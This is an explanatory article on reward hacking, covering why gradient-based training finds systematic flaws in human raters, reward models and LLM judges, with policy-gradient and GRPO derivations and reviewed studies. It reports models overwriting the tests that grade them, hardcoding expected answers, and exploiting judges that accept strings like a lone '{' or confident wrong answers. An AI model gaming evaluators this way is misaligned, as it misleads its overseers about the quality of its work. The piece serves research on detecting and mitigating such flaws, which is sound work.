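# Why gradient-based training readily discovers flaws in human and model evaluators

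## What does it mean to say that training finds an evaluator's flaws?

Reward hacking is a training failure in which a model's scores rise while the quality they should measure stalls or falls. It can happen whenever the evaluator (whatever assigns the scores) makes mistakes that favour bad responses. AI safety researchers have long argued that gradient-based training, the standard way of adjusting a neural network in many small steps, readily finds such mistakes. The mistakes follow patterns that are easy for the model to produce, while the behaviour the designers intended is often hard to produce.

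Training finds a flaw in an evaluator when a sampled response that benefits from the flaw gets a high score and becomes more common as a result. "Finds" is a figure of speech, because nothing in the process has to look for the flaw or represent it as one.

### How a model learns from scores

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The pretrained model can continue almost any document, but it has no particular tendency to answer a question correctly. Developers usually then train it further on example answers. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt, the evaluator scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and write it as π(y | x),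 a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x.

Training requires too many scores for people to practically provide them all. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, collected 76,800 scored responses in each training run, even though the runs and the model were small. Developers therefore automate the evaluator in one of a few ways.

The older way is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the usual assumption behind it, the Bradley–Terry model. If R\*(x, y) is the real worth of response y, the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₀ is

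P(y₁ preferred to y₀) = σ(R\*(x, y₁) − R\*(x, y₀)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two equally good responses each win half the time, and a response better by 2 units wins about 88% of the time. This assumption allows for rater errors, but only random ones, which are more common when the responses are close in quality. If raters regularly prefer longer answers regardless of quality, the reward model will learn to give longer answers higher scores.

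In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), developers use a verifier for tasks with checkable answers. The verifier may be a program that compares the final answer with a reference. Where a program cannot make the comparison, as with a proof or an answer that has many equivalent forms, developers often prompt another language model, called an LLM judge, to grade the response.

### True reward and proxy reward

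Each of these evaluators gives a score that stands in for the one designers would ideally give. Ackermann and colleagues call the evaluator's score the proxy reward, R, and the ideal score the true reward, R\*. The designers want a policy with a high average true reward, J\* = E[R\*(x, y)], but training raises the average proxy reward, J = E[R(x, y)], because R is the only score available.

Suppose a judge grades answers to mathematics problems, and its only flaw is that it often accepts wrong answers that end with a confident line such as "I have checked this result and it is correct". The policy writes 100 responses to a hard problem. Five are right, and the judge accepts them all. Thirty are wrong but end with a confident line, and the judge accepts 18 of them. The other 65 are wrong and hesitant, and the judge rejects them all. The judge has rewarded 23 responses, 18 of them wrong, so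 the proxy reward averages 0.23 while the true reward averages 0.05.

Those 18 are false positives: bad responses that the evaluator accepts. A false negative is a good response that it rejects, as when a program expecting "0.5" turns down "one half". When both rewards are simply 1 or 0, the two kinds of error account for the whole gap between proxy and truth:

J − J\* = Pr(false positive) − Pr(false negative).

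Both probabilities depend on the policy as well as the evaluator. If the policy writes the confident line more often, the gap will widen even if the evaluator stays the same.

Giving a judge the correct answers does not always protect it from exploitation. In one run by Ackermann and colleagues, a small model trained on grade-school mathematics problems against a judge that was given the correct answers, and the true reward still collapsed. They could detect the collapse only because they had a second way of scoring the responses. This is easy in mathematics, where a program can compare final answers. For open-ended work, experimenters must instead use a better evaluator than the one used in training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training against a single verifier that checks a list of criteria, then rescoring the same responses with a panel of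 three frontier models that must all agree on each criterion. The panel is a stronger reference but can still be wrong, since its members matched human graders about as well as human graders match one another.

### The argument in four premises

The case that training will readily find an evaluator's flaws rests on four premises.

1. *The evaluator's errors are systematic.* An error of this kind depends on some property of the prompt or response, so it recurs whenever the property does. The imagined judge does not misgrade a random selection of answers. It misgrades answers with a confident last line. Real judges have odder weaknesses. Lyu and colleagues gave several of them meaningless strings in place of answers to 471 mathematics problems, and recorded the share that each judge accepted, its false-positive rate for that string. One judge accepted a lone opening brace, "{", on 63% of the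 problems and the bare words "Thought process:" on 61%.

2. *The errors attach to features that are cheap to produce.* A confident sentence takes a dozen words, and the same dozen words serve for every problem. The policy needs no new ability to write them.

3. *The evaluator rewards those features consistently.* If the confident line worked one time in fifty, it would seldom beat an honest attempt. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports a direct test, with verifiers that wrongly accepted any response containing a planted trigger. With "python" as the trigger and acceptance certain, training collapsed. At 80% acceptance it was badly delayed but did not fully collapse, and at 50% the model no longer exploited the trigger at all. Half the time sounds generous, but the trigger had to compete with correct answers.

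4. *The intended behaviour is harder to reach.* A toy task in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes the difference countable. The model must replace each of six digits with a two-digit code and write out the resulting twelve digits, all of them 1s and 2s. The verifier checks only the last two. A correct response takes six replacements and a passing one takes a single replacement. Someone guessing at random would write the whole answer correctly once in 4,096 attempts and would satisfy the verifier once in four.

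The conclusion follows because training reinforces only responses that the policy has produced and the evaluator has rewarded. Early in training on a hard task, most of these responses may benefit from a flaw, as 18 out of 23 did in the example.

Each premise can hold to a greater or lesser degree, and any of them could be false. An evaluator could make only random errors, or errors that take skill to trigger. The task could be easy enough that correct answers outnumber false positives from the start. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard prompts.

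### Local search and the global optimum

Neural network training is a local search. It starts from the pretrained model and takes small steps, each depending on what the current policy happens to sample, so it isn't guaranteed to reach the global optimum, the policy with the highest proxy reward of all possible policies. The simpler argument, that training finds the proxy's flaws because it maximises the proxy reward, assumes that training does reach this optimum.

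The simple version can also mislead. The imagined judge accepts every right answer and 60% of the confident wrong ones, so a perfect maximiser of its scores would answer every problem correctly, earning 1 each time, because confident errors would earn only 0.6 on average. A theory of perfect maximisers therefore predicts honest work in this case. It doesn't predict which kind of answer the model will give in the digit task, because the verifier gives full marks both to correct answers and to wrong ones with the right ending.

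Gradient-based training is a local search, so what it finds depends on where it starts. Early in training, the policy rarely gets hard problems right, and each new problem needs its own calculation, but a confident line that the evaluator rewards can be reused unchanged. Training can therefore make the policy use that line much more often before it becomes good at the mathematics. Whether training later reverses this depends on whether the policy still produces right answers often enough for training to favor them over the line.

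A flaw has no effect on training if the policy never produces a response that benefits from it, even if such a response would earn a perfect score. Because gradient-based training is a local search, it may never find a flaw that a perfect maximiser would find.

### Where the argument comes from

The best-known source is "AGI Ruin" (2022), AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. In item 20, he writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A system that learns their ratings faithfully therefore learns a distorted picture of what they want. More data of the same kind does not help, because the theory that best predicts the ratings also predicts the errors, including the cases where people mistakenly give higher scores. Yudkowsky concludes that a system that perfectly learned and maximised the rewards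 people assign would kill them.

Item 20 resembles the first of the four premises, but it is about a perfect maximiser. The list addresses search order in item 16, which holds that the first workable solutions a bounded search finds will not share the goal they were trained on. Item 16 is about what a system comes to pursue internally, and the four-premise argument uses only the idea that it matters what a search finds first.

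Item 20 puzzled Eli Tyre, a writer on the rationalist forum LessWrong, who discussed it with the alignment researcher John Wentworth in a 2023 dialogue, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*. Tyre could see that a reward model would be wrong in places and that some value would be lost there, but not why a model that is "a little off, in a predictable direction" should be a catastrophe.

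Wentworth answered that "bias" is a misleading word for the problem because it suggests data that is roughly right everywhere. An evaluator like that would be fine, because if the proxy never differs from the true reward by more than ε on any response, the policy that scores best on the proxy falls at most 2ε short of the best possible true reward. Wentworth thinks human ratings are instead close to what people want in some regions and wildly wrong in others.

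Average accuracy is a poor guide to such regions. A judge may err on only one in a thousand of the starting policy's responses, but if that response has a feature the policy can repeat, training can raise the share of such responses from 0.1% to nearly all, and the judge's error rate rises with it. For example, Lyu and colleagues report that the judge that accepted a lone brace on 63% of problems had an accuracy of 0.979 in ordinary grading. The model it was built from was less accurate but accepted the brace on only 13% of problems.

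Tyre conceded only part of the point. At 20, he had tried to maximise the number of pages he read per day and drifted towards light, quick books. He thought this was an ordinary rough measure going wrong, with no strange region involved. But he accepted that the dangerous case is a measure that is very wrong somewhere. A commenter on *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* added a qualification, treating the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. If V and X are independent and extreme values are more common in V than in X, selecting very hard for U still yields a lot of V. Another commenter doubted that error and value are independent in the cases that matter. They are not independent in the example, because the confident line earns false credit only on wrong answers.

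### The sceptical reply

Zack Davis, another LessWrong writer, presented the strongest doubts in a 2024 fictional dialogue, *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*. Doomimir, the pessimist, argues that raters will approve things that merely look good, and that every such mistake pushes training towards modelling the raters instead of doing what they hoped for. Simplicia, the optimist, finds this plausible "as philosophy" but thinks the outcome depends on how deep learning behaves in practice. She points to small networks that learn modular arithmetic (the arithmetic of clock faces) exactly as intended, though countless other functions would fit the training data. She also mentions a video-game agent that learned to run right because the coin was always there. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training episodes was enough to fix this.

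Both examples are evidence that training doesn't always learn the wrong thing. They are weaker evidence about flawed evaluators, because the scores in them were correct. When the coin moved, the game still rewarded reaching the coin. A judge that favors confidence would keep rewarding it even when the confident answer was wrong.

Davis and Wentworth continued the argument in the comments, where Wentworth wrote as Doomimir and noted that he would not necessarily endorse every line. Davis granted that searching all possible programs for the one that collects the most thumbs-up would end badly. But real training starts from a model of human writing, changes it by a limited amount, and stops early, and Davis thought that such details could matter more than anything one can deduce about a perfect maximiser. Wentworth replied that a model can exploit raters without being a perfect maximiser, because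 it can pick up their mistakes one at a time. He added that the results would often go unnoticed. Raters who have no time to check citations will reward answers with detailed citations, real or invented, and will later say in a survey that the answers are good.

Davis is right that this is an empirical question. Once the argument is based on local search, experiments can test each of its premises, because each is a claim about particular evaluators, policies and tasks. Wentworth's last point implies that these experiments need a better measure of quality than the scores used in training.

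The argument is also narrower than much of the debate around it, because its four premises concern only how often a policy writes the confident line. A policy can write that line on every answer without any representation of the judge. Wentworth goes on to suggest that a trained system would come to aim at high ratings as such. Alex Turner, in "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022), argued against assuming this, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it and need not become something the model values.

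Three counterpoints apply even to this narrower claim. Neural networks can learn the right answer from heavily mislabelled data, so they may also learn it from noisy ratings. Developers can also add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the starting model. Finally, some flaws may be too rare or idiosyncratic for training ever to reinforce behaviour that exploits them, which might explain why language models do not try to bribe their raters.

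## How does a gradient step reinforce a flaw the evaluator accepts?

Training changes a policy by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the network, written together as θ. A policy-gradient method adjusts them in the direction that raises the average proxy reward fastest. For a single prompt x, that average is

J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) R(x, y),

a sum over every possible response. The scores R do not depend on θ, so only the probabilities change when θ does. Because ∇π = π ∇log π, the gradient is

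∇J = E[R(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y | x)],

where the average runs over responses that the policy itself writes. The vector ∇log π_θ(y | x) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make response y more likely. Probabilities always sum to 1, so these vectors average to zero, and subtracting a constant from every score leaves the gradient unchanged. Subtracting the mean score gives

∇J = E[(R(x, y) − J) ∇log π_θ(y | x)].

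The difference R − J is the response's advantage. A gradient step makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In practice, the algorithm estimates this gradient from a sample of responses.

The evaluator affects this formula only through the score it gives each sampled response, so the update is the same whether a response scored 1 because it was correct or by mistake. The update also doesn't isolate the part of the response that caused the mistake. In GRPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, every token of a response gets the same advantage, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. If a judge accepts a wrong answer because of its confident last line, the update makes both that line and the faulty algebra above it more likely. Over many updates, the line is reinforced more because it recurs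 in other accepted responses and the algebra does not.

### Competition between behaviours

The formula is easier to follow if each prompt allows only a few behaviours. Suppose behaviour i has an adjustable number θ_i, called a logit, and the policy chooses it with probability p_i = exp(θ_i) / Σ_j exp(θ_j). This rule is the softmax, which language models also use to choose each token. Raising θ_i raises p_i and lowers every other probability in proportion: ∂p_j/∂θ_i = p_j(1 − p_i) when j = i, and −p_j p_i otherwise. If behaviour i scores r_i on average and the policy's mean score is r̄ = Σ_j p_j r_j, then

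∂J/∂θ_i = Σ_j r_j ∂p_j/∂θ_i = p_i(r_i − r̄).

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) analyse the softmax policy gradient update in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*. Under this update, a behaviour's logit rises only if the policy sometimes produces that behaviour and it scores above average.

The imagined judge of mathematics answers gives these values:

| Behaviour | Share p_i | Average score r_i | r_i − r̄ | Push on the logit |
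|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.05 | 1.00 | +0.77 | +0.039 |
| Wrong, confident | 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.37 | +0.111 |
| Wrong, hesitant | 0.65 | 0.00 | −0.23 | −0.150 |

Confident errors get almost three times the push that right answers get because, although they score worse on average, the policy writes them six times as often. If we follow the equation forward in small steps, their share climbs from 30% to roughly 85%. By then the mean score is about 0.6, so a confident error no longer scores above average, and right answers, still under a tenth of the total, slowly take over.

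Mei and colleagues proved that this kind of recovery always happens eventually if the gradients are exact. After t steps, the policy's mean score is at most 1/(c²t) below the best behaviour's score, where c is the lowest probability of the best behaviour during training. Making c ten times smaller weakens the guarantee a hundredfold. Real training estimates its gradients from samples and often stops after a few hundred steps, so it may end while the exploit is still dominant.

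Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model how good and bad responses compete under GRPO, treating each response as simply good or bad and averaging out the randomness of sampling. If the grading is perfect, the share p of bad responses falls at a rate of η p^(3/2)(1 − p)^(3/2), where η sets the step size. The share of good responses therefore grows about 127 times more slowly at 1% than at 50%, and at exactly 0% it doesn't grow at all. An exploit that the evaluator favours follows the same pattern, growing slowly while it is rare and then fast.

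Training does not reinforce an exploit that fails to earn reward. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two models on programming tasks in which the model could overwrite the tests that graded it. In roughly the first ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but mostly with checks that their own programs failed. These attempts earned little reward, and the models moved towards honest solutions. When those also earned little, the models resumed rewriting the tests, this time in a way that earned reward. Both models showed this pattern with all five random seeds.

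### When accepted errors crowd out correct answers

Correct answers and exploits can both become more common at first, because both take probability from rejected responses. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* gives the condition under which exploits also gain on correct answers. Let h be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. For correct, wrongly accepted and rejected responses, let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in parameter space that make each group more likely. Then h grows exactly when

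(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + h‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The second term is never negative, and for fixed directions it grows with h. This creates a feedback loop, because the update favours exploits more as they make up a larger share of the accepted responses. The first term can have either sign. It is positive when the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours exploits over correct answers. With the imagined judge, this could happen if correct answers sound somewhat more confident than rejected ones and exploits sound more confident still. Reinforcing correct answers would then make the policy's responses sound more confident in general.

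If each group has its own logit, the first term equals −1 and the second equals 2h, so the ratio of exploits to correct answers rises only when exploits already make up more than half of what the verifier accepts. In a neural network, where the groups share parameters, the threshold can be higher or lower. The result assumes exact gradients and a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response. It also applies to a single moment in training, since the directions change as the policy changes.

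### One pattern on many prompts

A real training step combines updates from many prompts, and those updates can reinforce or cancel one another. Chatterjee (2020) proposed in *Coherent Gradients* that this explains why neural networks tend to learn common patterns before individual cases. Suppose m prompts each contribute a gradient of about the same length. Their sum is about m times as long as a single gradient if they all point the same way, but only about √m times as long if they are at right angles to one another. For 32 prompts, those factors are 32 and about 5.7.

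Updates that reward a fixed, confident line should point in similar directions because the text never changes, while updates that reward correct answers should vary with the calculation. Correct answers also share features, such as checking a step or using the rules of algebra, so their updates partly align too. The fixed line's advantage is therefore smaller than it would be if correct answers had nothing in common. Chatterjee's tests used a small network that classified handwritten digits, some with shuffled labels, and it learned the correctly labelled digits faster. Applying the idea to exploits in reinforcement learning is an extrapolation.

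*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) provides more direct evidence from 325 training runs on programming problems where a model could earn full reward without solving the problem. A simulator fitted to a few of these runs estimates how much reinforcing an exploit on one prompt increases exploitation on others. On the three prompts with the largest estimated effects, the model wrote shortcuts instead of real solutions. One program returned memorised answers for three grid sizes and zero for everything else.

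In one of Deng and colleagues' two environments, the prompt showed the example tests, and any program that passed them got full reward. Ordinary faulty programs that happened to pass were fairly common. Programs with the expected answers written in were much rarer, but they came to dominate training. This fits the explanation that updates accumulate across prompts for a reusable recipe but not for one-off mistakes, although Deng and colleagues did not isolate that cause.

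### Exposure

How quickly a policy collects rewards for an exploit depends on how often it produces the exploit and how often the evaluator accepts it. Lyu and colleagues call the first quantity the policy's propensity and multiply the two to get the exploit's exposure. With N responses per training step,

expected rewarded exploits per step = N × propensity × acceptance rate.

Suppose a judge scores 256 responses per training step and accepts an exploit 90% of the time. If 2% of the responses contain the exploit, training rewards it about 4.6 times per step. If only 0.01% contain it, training rewards it about once every 43 steps. Over 300 steps, the same flaw in the judge leads to roughly 1,380 rewards in the first case and seven in the second, even before the exploit becomes more common.

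The lower propensity is realistic. Before Lyu and colleagues taught their small model some exploits, only 19 of its 174,760 sampled answers (about 0.01%) matched any of the 14 patterns they studied. In the runs with taught exploits, the exploit with the highest exposure became established first.

Exposure, p_i r_i, omits the average reward r̄ that appears in the gradient on a logit, p_i(r_i − r̄). The two are nearly equal when the evaluator rejects most responses, because r̄ is then small. But when an exploit's acceptance rate is close to the policy's average, the gradient is close to zero even if exposure is high. Lyu and colleagues had predicted that a message imitating a system notice would become more common in one run, but its frequency stayed flat. The judge accepted it 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the starting policy's responses overall, so using it gained almost nothing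 over an ordinary attempt.

The exploit's starting frequency also does not determine when it will take over. Deng and colleagues defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses were exploits. Some policies that began with more exploitation reached onset later than others that began with less, and onset varied even between repeated runs of the same recipe. Sampling more responses per prompt could make onset earlier, since it gave a rare exploit more chances to appear. Presenting easy problems first also led to earlier onset than many other orderings. Deng and colleagues suggest that this ordering concentrates the hard problems late in training, when few correct answers compete with the exploit.

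### Why hard prompts make each exploit count for more

GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, measures each response against others to the same prompt. It samples a group, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Take a group of eight in which the evaluator accepts a fraction q and gives rewards of 1 or 0. The mean is q. The 8q accepted responses lie 1 − q above it and the 8(1 − q) rejected ones lie q below it, so the usual estimate of the variance, which divides by seven instead of eight, is

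[8q(1 − q)² + 8(1 − q)q²] / 7 = 8q(1 − q)/7.

An accepted response therefore has the advantage

A = (1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

Versions that divide by eight give √((1 − q)/q), as in *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026), which is about 7% larger.

| Accepted out of 8 | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | +1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
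| 6 | +0.54 | −1.62 |
| 7 | +0.35 | −2.47 |

An exploit that is the only accepted response in its group gets 4.6 times the advantage of one that shares its group with five other accepted responses. Most of this gap comes from subtracting the group mean. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages would be 0.875 and 0.25, still a factor of 3.5 apart.

*Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) gives a formula in which the sum of the absolute advantages in a group is largest when half the responses succeed, so hard prompts do not have more influence overall. But on a hard prompt, fewer responses share the positive advantage. When the evaluator accepts only one response, that response gets all of it, and if the response is an exploit, the correct answers get none.

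When the evaluator accepts every response in a group or rejects every one, all the advantages are zero and the prompt has no effect on the update. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports a run with groups of four in which 69% of the logged groups produced no gradient. If the policy never solves a problem, its honest attempts are all rejected and don't change the policy. But if one response in a group of eight is an exploit that the evaluator accepts, the update pushes the policy strongly towards the exploit and slightly away from each of the seven honest failures.

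In the first ten steps of Lyu and colleagues' runs, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard prompts and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones. The corresponding advantage of an accepted response was 1.7 to 2.0 on hard prompts and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones, so an accepted exploit counted about 2.6 times as much on a hard prompt. On easy prompts, an exploit that the judge accepts only half the time would score below average, and training would make it less likely. Both effects fit the finding that exploits took hold only on hard prompts, though the hard and easy problems also came from somewhat different sources.

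### Accurate evaluators that teach slowly

The same update is why an evaluator's accuracy can be a poor guide to how well a policy learns from it. Researchers usually measure accuracy by how often a reward model ranks two responses correctly, but the gradient depends on the size of the gaps between scores, mainly among responses that the current policy often produces. A reward model that scores three common responses 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 may rank them perfectly but barely change the policy.

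Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Reward variance is the variance of the scores across the policy's own responses to a prompt. If it is low at the start of training, raising the average of any reward, including the true reward, by a fixed amount takes time at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance a thousandfold makes this minimum time ten times longer. The theorem covers any policy that generates tokens one at a time using a softmax, as language models do, but it assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

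A second theorem assumes a simpler policy, with a separate logit for every complete response. For any starting policy of this kind, some perfectly accurate reward model makes the true reward rise arbitrarily slowly, while some almost completely inaccurate one makes it rise fast. The inaccurate model does this by scoring one good response much higher than everything else, even though it ranks the rest badly.

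Razin and colleagues tested the idea on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong reward model's scores as the true reward in place of human preferences. They compressed those scores to make an evaluator with perfect rankings and a reward variance of 0.111. Another reward model ranked only 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly but had a variance of 0.630. Training with the perfectly accurate evaluator raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with the less accurate ones. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, though the comparison covered only a handful of reward models.

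Training with the less accurate reward models started faster, but over longer runs the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall. High reward variance makes a policy quickly learn to produce whatever the evaluator scores highly, including outputs it scores highly by mistake.

### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) examines which individual mistakes matter when training updates take the form p_i(r_i − r̄). Its setting has a single prompt, a fixed set of possible responses, exact gradients, and a softmax policy in which each response has a fixed list of features. Reinforcing one response also raises the logits of others with similar features.

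Some mistakes are harmless. A bad response that gets the wrong score will generally not gain probability if that score is still below the policy's starting average. A wrong score also matters little if the response is very unlikely to begin with. Shang and colleagues proved that a policy trained on the true reward and one trained on a proxy that is wrong only about such responses stay close together for a given training time. But with features of length one, each extra unit of training time cuts the starting probability the guarantee permits by a factor of about 22,000, so the result does not establish that a rare exploit stays rare in a long run.

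The most obvious harmful mistake an evaluator can make is to score a bad response above the best one. A subtler mistake is to give a bad response a middling score when the policy already writes it more often than the best response. The confident line is an example, and gradient training can get stuck on it for a long time.

Scoring errors can also help, for the same reason. In one simulation, the best response had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. Training on these correct scores first concentrated the policy on the mediocre response and then stalled. When Shang and colleagues wrongly scored the mediocre response −1, the policy moved straight to the best one. They proved that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best response is unlikely enough at the start. This proof also assumes that the responses have unrelated features, so reinforcing one does not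 directly reinforce another.

The theory has had mixed success with real language models. Shang and colleagues trained four of them with 13 reward models each and tried to predict which reward models would work best. An accuracy measure that ignored probably harmless errors was usually a better predictor than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with the improvement in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

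They also trained a model to follow two instructions at once. When it already followed one much more often than the other, giving half credit for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while giving credit only for following both could teach it both. In other cases with similarly unequal starting rates, half credit taught both instructions quickly and giving credit only for following both failed, so the starting rates alone did not determine the outcome.

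## Are the errors of human and model evaluators systematic?

The judge in the worked example was flawed by assumption. To learn whether real evaluators have such flaws, researchers audit their scores before anyone trains a policy against them. If an evaluator's errors were random, its mistakes on equally good responses would be unrelated to length or tone, and two evaluators grading the same responses would not tend to make mistakes on the same ones. Auditors can therefore change one property of a response, keep its quality fixed and see whether the score changes. They can also compare several evaluators' mistakes on the same responses.

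### What human raters reward

People choose the longer of two responses somewhat more often than chance. Findeis and colleagues (2025), cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), had a language model apply the rule "prefer the longer response". Its choices matched people's 57.1% of the time in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes between anonymous chatbots, and 57.7% of the time in the PRISM dataset, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

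A preference for length is not always an error, since longer answers often contain more. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), raters compared responses that were deliberately made to differ in quality. About 66% of their above-chance preference for the better response was associated with length, but the better responses were also usually longer, so the figure can't separate bias from good judgement. Bu and colleagues (2025), also covered in Lamparth and colleagues' review, tried two ways of removing length bias from reward models. Both methods more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people favoured the longer answer.

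Confidence gives clearer evidence of systematic error, because a confident tone doesn't make a false statement true. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) hypothesized that raters see assertive text as more likely to be true and complex language as a sign of a knowledgeable writer. Raters did miss more factual errors in assertive text, whether researchers varied the tone or only measured it.

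Studies collected by Lamparth and colleagues show that raters also favor responses that agree with the user. Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that whether a response matched the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of whether people preferred it. Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that preferred responses in several datasets were more validating and less direct than rejected ones.

These tendencies appear across many people, but individuals often disagree about single cases. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used a dataset in which 100 people per item had judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At least 80 of the 100 agreed on only 179 of 1,000 items. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites earlier work in which such disagreement often had structure rather than being just noise, and raises the possibility that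 working conditions also shift a single rater's judgements over time.

### What remains after pooling many raters

Pooling raters removes some of their errors and keeps others. Suppose rater j's opinion of a response is

s_j = R\* + b + q_j,

where R\* is the true reward, b is a bias that all raters share, and q_j is rater j's own quirk, which averages zero across people. The mean opinion of m raters is R\* + b + (q_1 + … + q_m)/m. If the quirks are independent with a standard deviation of 1, their mean has a standard deviation of 1/√m, which is about 0.03 for 1,000 raters. A shared bias of 0.2 stays at 0.2. For any one rater the quirk is typically five times as large as the shared bias, but after pooling the shared bias is about six times as large as what remains of the quirks.

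Averaging ratings reduces a bias that only some raters have, but doesn't remove it. If a tenth of raters dislike bullet points, the average includes a tenth of that dislike, however many raters the developers hire. A reward model fitted to pairwise choices doesn't compute this average exactly, but it learns from the same mixture of raters. Collecting more choices from the same population gives a more precise estimate of R\* + b without reducing b, which is Yudkowsky's point about more data.

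Reward models also have errors that do not come from raters. Developers usually build reward models from pretrained language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built from Llama scored words about agency (such as achievement) and communion (such as affection) differently from those built from Gemma. More preference data could shrink the gap, but in one type of reward model it was still striking after more than 630,000 preferences. The difference is systematic, and better ratings would not remove it, though it is not necessarily a mistake.

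In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) measured what a reward model had learned from a public dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They labelled each text's features and regressed the reward on them. Harmless text scored 2.09 points higher than harmful text, as intended, but scores were also notably sensitive to features the designers did not want to reward. Where language models labelling the data disagreed with the human choice, the reward model failed to match that choice in 26% of cases. Revel and colleagues trace much of this mismatch to confusing entries in the dataset, so the reward model may have been right in some of these cases and the human label wrong.

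### Biases in current reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) audited four recent reward models near the top of a standard leaderboard and an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model. To test for length bias, they used grade-school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a concise right answer and a padded right answer. The concise and wrong answers averaged under 190 words and the padded ones 477. A reward model without length bias would rank the right answer above the wrong one equally often whether it was concise or padded. The DeBERTa-based model favoured padded answers. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one.

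All five reward models penalised answers that expressed uncertainty. When Fein and colleagues began a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", the models' accuracy at ranking it above wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was blunt than when it expressed uncertainty. This resembles the weakness for confident wrong answers in the worked example.

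Fein and colleagues tested reward models for sycophancy, the tendency to favour agreement with the user. They used only questions on which a model already scored the right option highest, then added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. The models sided with the suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. DeBERTa sided with users about as often when they were wrong (63%) as when they were right (60%). The best of the newer models sided with users 24% of the time when they were wrong and 96% of the time when they were right.

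Two further biases had not previously been reported in reward models. Results varied by 2% to 28% depending on where the right answer appeared in a list. Scores also rose or fell with how typical a response's wording was of a particular language model. This second correlation was weak, averaging about 0.1, though it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models.

Fein and colleagues could remove some biases from reward models with a simple operation. Just before it gives a score, a reward model represents the response as a long list of numbers. The researchers found the direction in which these lists differ, on average, between long and short answers, and deleted that component. The same method worked for hedging and answer order, and average accuracy on a general benchmark hardly changed (70.1% before, 69.3% with all three corrections). A bias that a single direction largely captures is highly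 systematic. The method did not work for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with users who were wrong also reduced agreement with users who were right, or had other drawbacks.

An audit of this sort finds only the biases its designers think to test. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose biases, check them and refine the promising ones. For each candidate, they rewrote responses to add the feature without changing their length, then compared the reward model's scores with a strong language model's judgments. In a leading open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, 10 of 17 candidate features raised the reward even though the language model judged the responses better without them. These included triple spaces between words, made-up supporting details and an invented quotation from a named official. A language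 model's judgment is an imperfect standard, but few readers would think triple spaces improve a response. Wang and colleagues caution that a policy may not learn to exploit every bias in its reward model.

### A correction that passes its audit and then fails

Audits usually measure bias over a fixed collection of responses, while training compares responses to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues used best-of-N selection to show how much this difference can matter. In best-of-N selection, a policy writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

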